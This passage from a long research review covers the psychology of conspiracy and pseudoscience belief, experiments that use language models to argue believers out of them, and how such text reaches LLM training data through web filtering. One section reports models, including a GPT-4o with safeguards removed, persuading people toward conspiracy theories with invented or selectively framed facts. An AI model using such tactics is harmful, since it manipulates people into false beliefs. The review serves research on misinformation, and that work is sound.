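The adults who took part online gave the strongest correlations. At a correlation of −.33, about 39 percent of the more able half would be in the more believing half, compared with 61 percent of the less able half. The correlations may be stronger partly because these adults varied more than students do. The vocabulary questions may also have contributed, since they measure what people have picked up from reading as well as how well they reason, and people who read more have had more chances to come across a rebuttal. But the ability test had only three questions about numbers and ten about words, and short tests tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is.

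Ståhl and van Prooijen tested whether cognitive ability is linked to weaker belief in the paranormal and conspiracies in everyone, or only in people who care about being rational. In their first study, 343 Americans took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. One question gives the price of a bat and a ball together as $1.10, says that the bat is a dollar more expensive, and asks for the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5. Participants also rated how important it was to them to base their beliefs on logic and evidence. Among those who valued this highly, people who did better on the test believed less in both the paranormal and conspiracies, but scores were not reliably related to either belief among those who cared little about it.

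The second study, with the 322 adults in the table, repeated this finding for paranormal beliefs but not for conspiracies. When the researchers used the test of cognitive ability instead, more able people believed less in conspiracies even if they cared little about being rational, though the link was more than twice as strong among those who cared a great deal. Erceg and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their Croatian students but found no sign that the effect of intelligence depended on whether a person enjoyed thinking. The evidence therefore supports reasonably well the claim that ability helps only people who want to be rational when the beliefs are paranormal, but not when they are about conspiracies.

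In the first study, people who said they valued evidence scored higher on the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire (*r* = .23), and those who valued evidence but did badly on the reflection test scored highest. Many people who suspect secret plots apparently think of themselves as people who ask for proof.

The meta-analysis *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* reached the conclusion in its title by combining questionnaire studies about particular plots with ones about conspiracies in general. A 2022 meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz similarly found that people with lower cognitive ability believe more in conspiracies. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, call this result robust but dispute what it means. In the American sample of Torres and colleagues, years of schooling had only a very slight association with rejecting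 pseudoscience, while knowledge of basic scientific facts had a clearer one.

### Thinking habits compared with ability

Actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and revise them, usually correlates more strongly with contaminated mindware than intelligence does. Psychologists measure it with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". In Rizeq's student sample, it correlated at −.20 with conspiracy beliefs, −.44 with paranormal beliefs and −.56 with antiscience attitudes. It accounted for 31 percent of the variation in antiscience attitudes, compared with 5 percent for cognitive ability.

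Some of that 31 percent probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. Agreeing that gut feeling is better than science for making decisions already indicates how a person treats evidence, so the two questionnaires may be measuring the same attitude. This is less of a problem for the paranormal beliefs, because a statement about broken mirrors bringing bad luck has nothing to do with changing one's mind.

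Rizeq then put four predictors into one model: cognitive ability, cognitive reflection, open-minded thinking, and a tendency to confuse basic categories, such as taking "stars live in the sky" as literally true. Together they accounted for 25 percent of the variation in paranormal beliefs, 10 percent in conspiracy beliefs and 41 percent in antiscience attitudes. Neither ability nor reflection predicted any of the three once the model included open-minded thinking and category confusion. Rizeq concluded that ability does not determine these beliefs, which goes a little too far. More able students were also more open-minded (*r* = .34), and if ability helps people become open-minded, a model that holds open-mindedness constant leaves out that part of ability's effect.

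### Stanovich and Toplak reconsider conspiracy belief

In 2024 Stanovich and Toplak published a study of 747 people that compared conspiracy belief with the CART's whole range, using 18 subtests and four questionnaires about thinking habits. Earlier research had usually compared conspiracy belief with one or two measures of reasoning.

Superstitious thinking, actively open-minded thinking and probabilistic reasoning (the ability to handle chances and frequencies correctly) stood out as predictors of belief in false conspiracies. The result for probabilistic reasoning is the most informative because it comes from problems with right and wrong answers. People who tend to agree with questionnaire statements will score high on both superstition and conspiracy belief, which inflates the link between those two. That tendency cannot explain why believers do worse at probability problems. A plausible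 explanation is that people who underestimate how often coincidences happen think more of them need a cause.

Open-minded thinking correlated with belief in false conspiracies at −.41, which accounts for 17 percent of the variation. Earlier studies had mostly found correlations between −.20 and −.30. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that the difference comes from the questionnaire. The CART adds up answers about many specific false conspiracies, and another study that did the same found −.48. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues used the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, which asks about vaguer suspicions, and found −.36, −.20 and −.25 in three samples. If Stanovich and Toplak are right, open-minded people are better at rejecting specific false conspiracies than vague suspicions, which may not be false.

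Researchers check each item in a subtest by correlating people's answers to it with their total on all the other items. In the conspiracy subtest, this correlation was between .53 and .73 for 23 of the 24 items, but only .39 for the item about global warming. Whatever led people to accept the other conspiracies had less influence on their answers to this item, and politics probably influenced them too.

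Stanovich and Toplak had also lost confidence in their own antiscience subtest. They still considered it much less biased than earlier antiscience scales, but now thought that such measures leave too much room for bias. This is consistent with Stanovich's view that people are right to trust universities less on politically charged subjects. Someone who agrees that scientific evidence is usually biased may be thinking of those subjects, and the subtest would still count the answer as contamination.

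Their largest change was to regard conspiratorial thinking as a cognitive style. The CART had treated conspiracy belief as contaminated mindware, meaning a store of poorly justified beliefs. They changed their view after looking at the three best predictors and at what predicts belief in conspiracies that really happened. The abstract of a 2026 talk from the same research programme, *Conspiratorial Thinking, Contested Beliefs and Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, describes the change in the same terms.

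The difference between holding a false belief and being suspicious in general matters in practice. Suppose two people both believe that the moon landings were staged. One heard it from an uncle, never thought much about it and suspects nothing else. The other assumes that official accounts of most things are false. A good documentary might be enough to correct the first person's one false belief. The second could give up the moon story and still be just as ready to accept the next one, but would also have been quicker than most to suspect Watergate. Unlike a store of false beliefs, a suspicious style can lead to true beliefs when there is real wrongdoing to suspect.

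A learned habit of suspecting plots is still mindware, though, and it is still contaminated if it leads the person into false beliefs or self-defeating action. The change means that the habit can't be called contaminated until someone has checked how often it goes wrong.

Stanovich and Toplak followed this up with *Reorienting the Study of Conspiratorial Thinking in Psychology* (2025), which introduced a Hidden Causal Forces scale to measure the broad way of thinking that they believe lies behind most specific conspiracy beliefs. The scale has a similar purpose to the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, which they had criticised for covering too narrow a range of suspected conspirators. Two of the questionnaire's five statements concern secret dealings in government and politics, but none mentions corporations, the military or the police. This may be why conservatives score slightly higher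 on the questionnaire.

### Whether the scales measure suspicion or error

Roland Imhoff, a psychologist who helped develop the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, and his colleague Tisa Bertlich raise the more basic objection that most questionnaires about conspiracies contain only false or far-fetched theories. A person may agree with these theories because they suspect secret plots or because they accept implausible statements of any kind, and the score does not distinguish between these reasons. Imhoff and Bertlich therefore consider the link with low ability rather trivial, as it may only show that people who reason less well are more likely to accept false claims.

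They support this with two studies by Marius Frenken and colleagues. The researchers made up several conspiracy theories, had people rate how plausible they were, and kept the three rated most plausible and the three rated least. In one of the plausible theories, a shadowy organisation uses artificial intelligence to influence elections. In one of the implausible ones, the government of an invented country stages a terrorist attack on a train station to stay in power. A new group then rated how strongly they believed each theory. The group was made up of 271 people from Britain and the United States, according to PsyPost's *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories*. Those who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or who found deep meaning in grand but empty sentences, believed the implausible theories more. Neither measure was linked to belief in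 the plausible ones.

The two sets of theories could have differed in other ways, so the second study kept the theory the same and changed the evidence. Participants read about an event and several possible explanations, one of which was a conspiracy. Over three rounds they received further evidence, which supported the conspiracy for some and an ordinary explanation for others. When the evidence favored the ordinary explanation, people who believed in the conspiracy again tended to find meaningless statements profound and to have a less rational thinking style. The study found no such association when the evidence supported the conspiracy.

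This is good evidence that the choice of theories produces much of the usual correlation. But better thinkers did not believe the well-supported conspiracy more than others did, even though following the evidence should have led them to. Perhaps they are also more reluctant to believe in conspiracies to begin with, and the two tendencies cancelled out.

The same problem affects research on the consequences of conspiracy belief. Bertlich and Imhoff found that people who scored high on the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale supported democratic principles less, which looks like a harmful effect of suspicion. In a later study they also asked about implausible statements unrelated to conspiracies. The link between conspiracy belief and attitudes to democracy collapsed once they took those answers into account.

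Vaguer questions solve only part of the problem. Frenken and colleagues found that conspiracy mentality correlated with belief in both plausible and implausible theories, though somewhat more with the implausible ones, and that people with high scores still did slightly worse on the measures of thinking. Other psychologists have tried to separate good suspicion from bad within one questionnaire. The items in *The Conspiracy Mentality Scale* formed two groups, one of which reflected rational scepticism. *The Critical Thinking About Conspiracies (CTAC) Test* instead has people evaluate fictional conspiracies, so that their knowledge of real ones cannot decide their answers.

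### Real conspiracies

A 1960s questionnaire that counted it as irrational to believe the American government was infiltrating activist groups to undermine them would have scored people who were right as irrational. Some activists suspected this at the time but had little proof. Burglars calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI then took files from one of the bureau's offices and gave them to the press. The files exposed COINTELPRO, a secret programme that had been doing what the activists suspected.

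Some current statements carry a similar risk. Brotherton and colleagues started from 75 statements, including "The government keeps many important secrets from the public", which is true of any country with an intelligence service. One of Rizeq's conspiracy statements is that the government blames other people to hide its own criminal activity. Some governments do, so a well-informed person might agree.

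The philosopher Charles Pigden has argued since the 1990s that, because conspiracies do happen, nobody can dismiss a theory merely for alleging one. Another philosopher, Brian Keeley, suggested that many of the bad theories can be told from the good by how long people have investigated the alleged plot, since finding nothing after decades is evidence against it. In the example of the archive search for a crashed alien craft, one failed search lowered the believer's estimate only from 30 to 22.5 percent, but ten independent failed searches of that quality would lower it to less than 1 percent. The searches have to be independent because a cover-up that can hide the evidence from one might hide it from all of them. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, call the theories that have failed this test "mature" false conspiracies, and distinguish them from new ones, which may yet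 turn out to be true.

How much suspicion is reasonable also depends on where a person lives. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith gives the example of Romania, where people have lived through one government conspiracy after another and would be unwise not to expect more. Surveys find more conspiracy mentality in countries with more corruption. Imhoff and Bertlich predict that in such countries the link between suspicion and poor reasoning should shrink or even reverse. They point out that their evidence comes from Germany, where hidden powers do not usually control politicians, although PsyPost reports that the participants in Frenken's first study were British and American. Testing the prediction properly would require giving the same questionnaires and reasoning tests in countries with very different levels of corruption.

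The useful skill is telling real conspiracies from false ones. Stanovich and Toplak measured it in about 680 Americans by asking about both. People who generally believed the government were less likely to accept false conspiracies, but also much less likely to accept true ones. People who saw hidden forces everywhere accepted more of both. Of all the traits measured, actively open-minded thinking had the strongest link with telling the two apart (*r* = .36, or 13 percent of the variation). Open-minded people clearly rejected more of the false conspiracies. They also accepted slightly more of the true ones, but that difference could be chance. The 2026 talk describes open-minded thinking as a significant predictor of belief in true conspiracies as well, but these figures do not support that.

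### Politically slanted items

A questionnaire can make one political side look more gullible by including more of the false stories that side likes. American conservatives are more likely than liberals to regard global warming as a hoax, so a scale with several climate items will give them higher scores. Stanovich and Toplak deliberately chose disputed claims that should appeal to liberals instead. One was that the Trump campaign had staged the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Nearly 29 percent of the sample agreed at least to some extent, and liberals found the claim more believable than conservatives did (*r* = .34). A third of the sample agreed that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students, and liberals were again more likely to agree (*r* = .24).

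Liberals score higher on the measure of open-minded thinking, with a correlation of .36 in this sample, which has raised suspicion that the measure is politically biased. In older versions, part of the difference comes from statements containing the word "belief". These inflate the link with religion and politics, possibly because religious people take the word to mean their faith. Stanovich and Toplak had removed those statements here, but a link remained. People with high scores were less likely to believe either of the two claims about Trump and the universities, with correlations of −.15 and −.21. If the scale only measured liberal opinion, they should have been more likely to believe them. They also scored lower on both left-wing and right-wing authoritarian attitudes.

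This is a fair defence of the scale, though the correlations are small and open-minded people were no better than others at rejecting some of the disputed claims. They were about as likely as anyone else to agree that the way the founders set up the United States ensures that only white people can be truly free and successful there. Answers to questions like this are hard to interpret because they mix a factual claim with a moral judgment, in this case about American history. A person can agree in order to express the judgment without believing that no black American has ever succeeded. *Reorienting the Study of Conspiratorial Thinking in Psychology* found that the best explanation of conspiracy belief depends strongly on whether the conspiracy is partisan, so results about moon landings and aliens may not carry over to conspiracies that people argue about at elections.

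## Changing such beliefs in people

Better evidence should change people's minds if, as Levy argues, they hold contaminated beliefs because they have met misleading evidence. It should achieve little if they hold those beliefs for social rewards or protect them with ready-made excuses. Psychologists have tried teaching people to think critically, warning them before they meet a false claim, and correcting them afterwards. More recently, they have had language models argue with believers one-on-one.

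### Courses, warnings and corrections

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants in total and found that most of the interventions did not work. It reports effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If *d* is 0.4, the average person who received the intervention believes in conspiracy theories less strongly than about 66 percent of the people who did not receive it. If *d* is 1, the figure is 84 percent.

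Only one study in the review tested whole courses. A class on pseudoscience reduced students' conspiracy beliefs by *d* = 1.07, while a class on research methods made no reliable difference. Students apparently don't apply general lessons about evidence to conspiracy theories unless someone shows them what is wrong with claims of that kind. This partly supports Levy's doubts about teaching critical thinking. But the study compared the same students before and after the course, and by the end they must have known which answers their teacher hoped for. If they chose the class, they may also have been more willing than most to change their minds.

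Inoculation means giving people a weakened version of a false argument, together with its refutation, before they encounter the argument at full strength. In one experiment, an inoculation that supplied facts had an effect of *d* = 1.31, the largest in the review, and one that exposed faulty logic had an effect of 0.91. These figures measure how much persuasion a warning can prevent, and preventing persuasion is easier than removing a belief someone already has. Inoculation also requires predicting which false claim people are about to encounter.

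Corrections that come afterwards have smaller effects. In one study, rational counterarguments reduced conspiracy belief by *d* = 0.27 compared with a control group, and neither ridicule (0.20) nor empathy (0.10) had a reliable effect. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, cite an average effect of 0.40 for health communication. Some experiments instead prompt people to think analytically just before asking about conspiracies, and the review lists effects of 0.34 to 0.49. However, *Fighting fire with fire* (2025) describes the effects of such prompts as limited or dependent on context, and the results of all these remedies together as "modest and mixed".

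### Arguing with believers one at a time

People can believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons, which a standard correction may not address. Committed believers also often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that these two problems explained why corrections had failed, so in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* they used a language model to answer each believer individually.

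Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who gave it at least 50 continued. The model then received each person's reasons and rating, along with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong, and the two exchanged three rounds of messages in about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated their own statement again.

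In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (*d* = 1.15), and 27 percent of the treated believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the controls. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (*d* = 0.79). The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant return of the belief.

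These values of *d* are much larger than those for ordinary corrections, partly because the experiments included only people whose starting ratings were in the upper half of the scale. Those ratings varied little, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large *d*. In the first experiment the standard deviation was about 15. If it had been 25, the same fall would have given a *d* of 0.67.

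In 2026 the journal Science, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but still showed that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the drop lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

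Ballot and colleagues, a separate group in the Netherlands and Germany, tried the method on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points in the treatment group and hardly moved in the control group (*d* = 0.63). The effect was smaller than in the original experiments but larger than the 0.40 that Ballot and colleagues cite for ordinary health corrections.

The method works less well on other kinds of contaminated belief. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories but by only 5 for other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscience. However, the two results came from different people, because the researchers asked for another kind of belief only from participants who hadn't named a conspiracy.

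### Which part of the conversation matters

A chatbot might have this effect because of the facts it supplies, or because it is polite, patient or fluent, or seems impartial. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations separately by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
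|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the model wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change, which removed evidence, clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model told stories, drew analogies and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. When asked what had persuaded them, most people who had changed their minds mentioned facts and logic.

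In a second experiment, with 903 believers, some participants received a single message from the model, tailored to their belief, and could not reply. The single message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation.

The experiments could detect only large differences, of at least about 6 or 7 points in the first experiment, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still have a small effect. The version without evidence also lacked sources and precise detail, so nobody yet knows which of these matters most.

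Who people think they are talking to may matter too. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and the label made no difference. Ballot and colleagues found that belief fell nearly twice as much when participants thought they were debating a human, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on questions of health. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that, in conversations about economic misconceptions, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. These results are consistent with the finding about evidence, since people have good reason to discount facts from a source they distrust.

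### Theories that are still forming

If the method works mainly by supplying facts, it should be less effective when few facts exist. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After the first, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The researchers randomly assigned people who believed a conspiracy theory about the event (472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second) to a conversation about their theory, a list of 15 checked facts about the event, or an unrelated chat.

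The conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat in the first experiment and by 7.5 points more in the second. It reduced belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The effect is real but roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study.

With so little known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about old conspiracies. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked what evidence would change the person's mind, and recommended reliable sources. Pointing out that nobody has any evidence of a plot is itself a reasoned argument, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that conversations without evidence achieve little. The believers also had little evidence, and their beliefs may not have had time to become firm.

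The researchers also tested whether the benefits lasted. Two months later, after a second gunman threatened Trump, people who had had the first conversation were less likely to say that the truth about the new event would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, however, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church mass shooting that happened a few weeks later. The evidence that one conversation makes people less likely to believe the next conspiracy theory is weak.

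### How closed these beliefs are to evidence

These results suggest that conspiracy believers can respond to evidence. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23 percent of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. In the 2024 study, belief fell even among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, though only by about 6 points. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also reduced belief in those theories, which are centuries old.

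The results fit Levy's account best and are harder to reconcile with Williams's, which rests on social rewards. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. But these conversations were private, and participants could change an answer on a questionnaire without losing friends.

But most believers remained believers. Some of the people the model failed to persuade complained that it was biased or untrustworthy, which may be fair criticism or one of the immunizing strategies Boudry describes. The participants were also paid online survey takers, who may not include the most committed believers. If Mercier is right that many believers hold their theories idly, the experiments may have mostly changed beliefs that were never very firm.

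The conversations also did more to correct single beliefs than to change a general habit of suspicion. In the 2024 study, belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by only about 3 points on the same 100-point scale.

### When the model argues for the conspiracy

People who respond to evidence can also be swayed by false evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief could rise or fall.

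| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth gave the model no consistent advantage. When the safeguards were removed, participants even rated the arguments for a conspiracy as stronger than those against it, and as containing more new information. People can't check a dozen factual claims in the middle of a conversation, so an invented fact can be as persuasive as a real one. The effect in the earlier experiments is better described as openness to whatever seems to be evidence than as openness to truth.

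Truth had other advantages. When the unsafeguarded model argued against the theory, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. In the last of the four experiments, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favor. Arguments for it had a much smaller effect on what they would post, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public.

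Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success in promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds. Sometimes it started gathering accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote one, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against conspiracies despite being told to promote them, so belief in them fell by 14 points.

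### What a model has to know to answer a believer

In the *Just the Facts* conversations, one of the models mentioned that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the flag's appearance proves that the moon landings were staged, but most other people would have no reason to be told it. To answer a believer point by point, a model has to understand what the believer takes as evidence, why it seems convincing and what is wrong with it.

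The participants supplied their own reasons, so a model doesn't need prior exposure to every claim, but it does need a source for its answers. Costello, Rabb and colleagues attribute the success against old theories to training data that contain decades of human investigation and rebuttal. Such texts usually repeat a false claim to refute it, so a corpus with no trace of the claims would also lack many of the answers. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model generated the false statement that Kirk had not been killed, presumably because its training data ended before the shooting.

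A model could learn a great deal about conspiracy theories from text by their critics alone. The experiments don't show how much text by critics or by believers a model needs, because all used finished commercial models and none varied the training data.

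## How conspiracy and pseudoscience text reaches training data

Developers take most of their training text from the web and select it mainly by how it is written, not by whether it is true. That is the main way conspiracy theories and false cures get into a corpus. Companies often treat the details of this selection as trade secrets, according to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) in *The FineWeb Datasets*, so the best descriptions come from open projects. In the pretraining data that the *Olmo 3* report describes, 76 percent of the tokens came from web pages, 14 percent from academic documents, 7 percent from code and 0.04 percent from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

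### From a web page to a corpus

A long, tidy article on a wellness site claiming that a herbal tonic cures back pain can enter a training corpus through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived the web since 2007. So can short, angry posts on a public forum saying that the moon landings were fake. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more each month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, and so misses much of social media, but blogs are among its largest sources. The crawl doesn't favour well-written sites. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found almost no correlation between how much of a site Common Crawl collects and how highly any of the quality classifiers it tested rates the site's text.

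The Olmo developers started from 104 of these crawls and discarded nearly everything:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from the crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Before any filtering, a program extracts each page's text and drops the menus and page code. This can also remove clues that human readers use. A visitor to the wellness site sees the article next to a shop selling the tonic, but the model may get only the article.

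The rule-based filters then remove pages from blocklisted spam and pornography sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. Olmo's filters also keep only English pages. For FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, Penedo and colleagues added rules that drop a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation or at least 67 percent are shorter than 30 characters. The moon thread could easily fail these tests, but the tonic article would pass because it is written in full sentences and paragraphs.

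Removing duplicates matters more for conspiracy theories, because people copy them so much. If 500 sites repost the same article about a secret plot, removing exact copies leaves one. A chain letter becomes common by being copied, but this step takes away most of that advantage. Rewritten versions are harder to catch. FineWeb's developers compared the five-word sequences in each pair of pages, using a method that detects a pair with similarity *s* with probability

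1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The MinHash deduplication used for FineWeb has a 98.8 percent chance of flagging two documents as duplicates if their similarity is 0.85, but only about a 5 percent chance if it is 0.5. When many people retell a conspiracy theory in their own words, the versions are different enough that many of them will stay in the corpus.

FineWeb's developers also removed duplicates only within each crawl, not across all 96. They had tried removing them across crawls, but in an old crawl the 10 percent of text they kept was worse than the 90 percent they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. As a result, an astrology page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times.

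### What quality filters reward

After these steps, developers usually score the remaining pages with a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web text. The choice of examples determines which pages score well. For GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit posts with enough upvotes as its examples of good text.

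Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085). With so many articles, the test would probably have detected any difference large enough to matter. The filter gave a 93 percent probability of being high quality to an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death by pressing shops to refuse them food.

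Subject and style affected the scores much more. Student essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. Human examiners' marks for the essays correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (*r* = 0.12). In school newspapers, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. A conspiracy theory written like political journalism would score well on this filter.

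Newer filters are trained on different examples. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a classifier to imitate its scores. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. They instructed Llama to award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and exercises. The instructions don't mention accuracy, though Llama may still have marked down claims it recognised as false.

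The filter for DCLM, another open corpus, learned from different examples of good text. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), these were OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this choice favours the style of questions and answers over that of an encyclopedia. The Olmo developers used the same two sources and added chatbot conversations. If the tonic article opens with "Why does my back hurt?" and gives a friendly, confident explanation, it resembles the text that the DCLM filter scores highly.

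These filters rate quality quite differently. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the top 1,000 sites for pages rated highly by FineWeb-Edu's classifier with the top 1,000 for a DCLM-based one, and found only 368 sites on both lists. Its developers combined several classifiers to keep more good pages, but this also gives a bad page more chances to get in.

A change of style alone can get a web page past a training data filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three educational classifiers they tested scored the new versions higher on average, and 5 to 7 percent of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Some of the rewritten pages may have been easier to learn from. But when people scored 100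 of the documents by the same criteria, they gave 0.77 points less on average than a Llama model did, which suggests that the classifiers learned from scores that were too generous.

Quality filters probably remove some contaminated text, because much of it is badly written. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were generally worse than those trained on FineWeb at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, two sites where conspiracy theories are common, so the educational filter seems to have removed a lot of similar writing. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu also did better on exam questions, with the score on one test of school science rising from 46 to 57 percent. Text suitable for schools is presumably more accurate than the average web page. The filters still let through well-written pseudoscience, which may also be the most persuasive kind.

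### How the mix can multiply a page

Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics using labels from *Organize the Web* (2025), then divided each topic into 20 levels of quality. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures and chose the proportions they predicted would score best on a set of test questions. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. A page about politics or entertainment was therefore less likely to be used, whether or not it was true.

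Within a topic, they repeated the best-rated pages. In one example from the report, they discarded the bottom 40 percent and used each page in the top 5 percent seven times. The moon thread would probably be discarded. The tonic article is ranked only against other pages on its topic, and if its style puts it in the top 5 percent, the model trains on it seven times. The report's main account of this process includes no check of whether a page is true, though some developers do add filters aimed at false content.

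### How much of it a corpus contains

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of what share of a large training corpus promotes conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. The best-known early audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google made from a single web crawl. Dodge and colleagues measured where the text came from, how much of it overlapped with standard tests, and how it described ethnic groups. Google Patents supplied the most text, and Wikipedia and large newspapers were also prominent. A 2023 analysis of C4, cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), found conspiracy theories and propaganda in the corpus, but that finding doesn't establish how much there was.

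Ratings of whole websites can't fill this gap, because they cover too few sites. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one of the largest sets of expert ratings, which covers 11,520 sites. Its graph of the web from one month of Common Crawl has at least 45 million sites, so the experts had rated at most about one in 4,000. Topic labels don't help either, since "Science and Technology" can include both a page promoting perpetual motion and a page explaining why it is impossible. A keyword search would likewise count pages that debunk a claim with those that promote it.

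Researchers could usefully estimate the share of web pages that promote conspiracy theories or pseudoscience by having people or a model label a random sample. If 50 of 10,000 pages did, the share would be 0.5 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. FineWeb's developers had Llama score 460,000 pages for educational value, so labeling 10,000 should be affordable. Deciding what to count would be harder, and the questionnaires psychologists use have the same problem. Even a small share could be a lot of text. If one in a thousand of Olmo 3's web tokens came from such pages, they would supply 4.5 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

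### Reliable news sites that block crawlers

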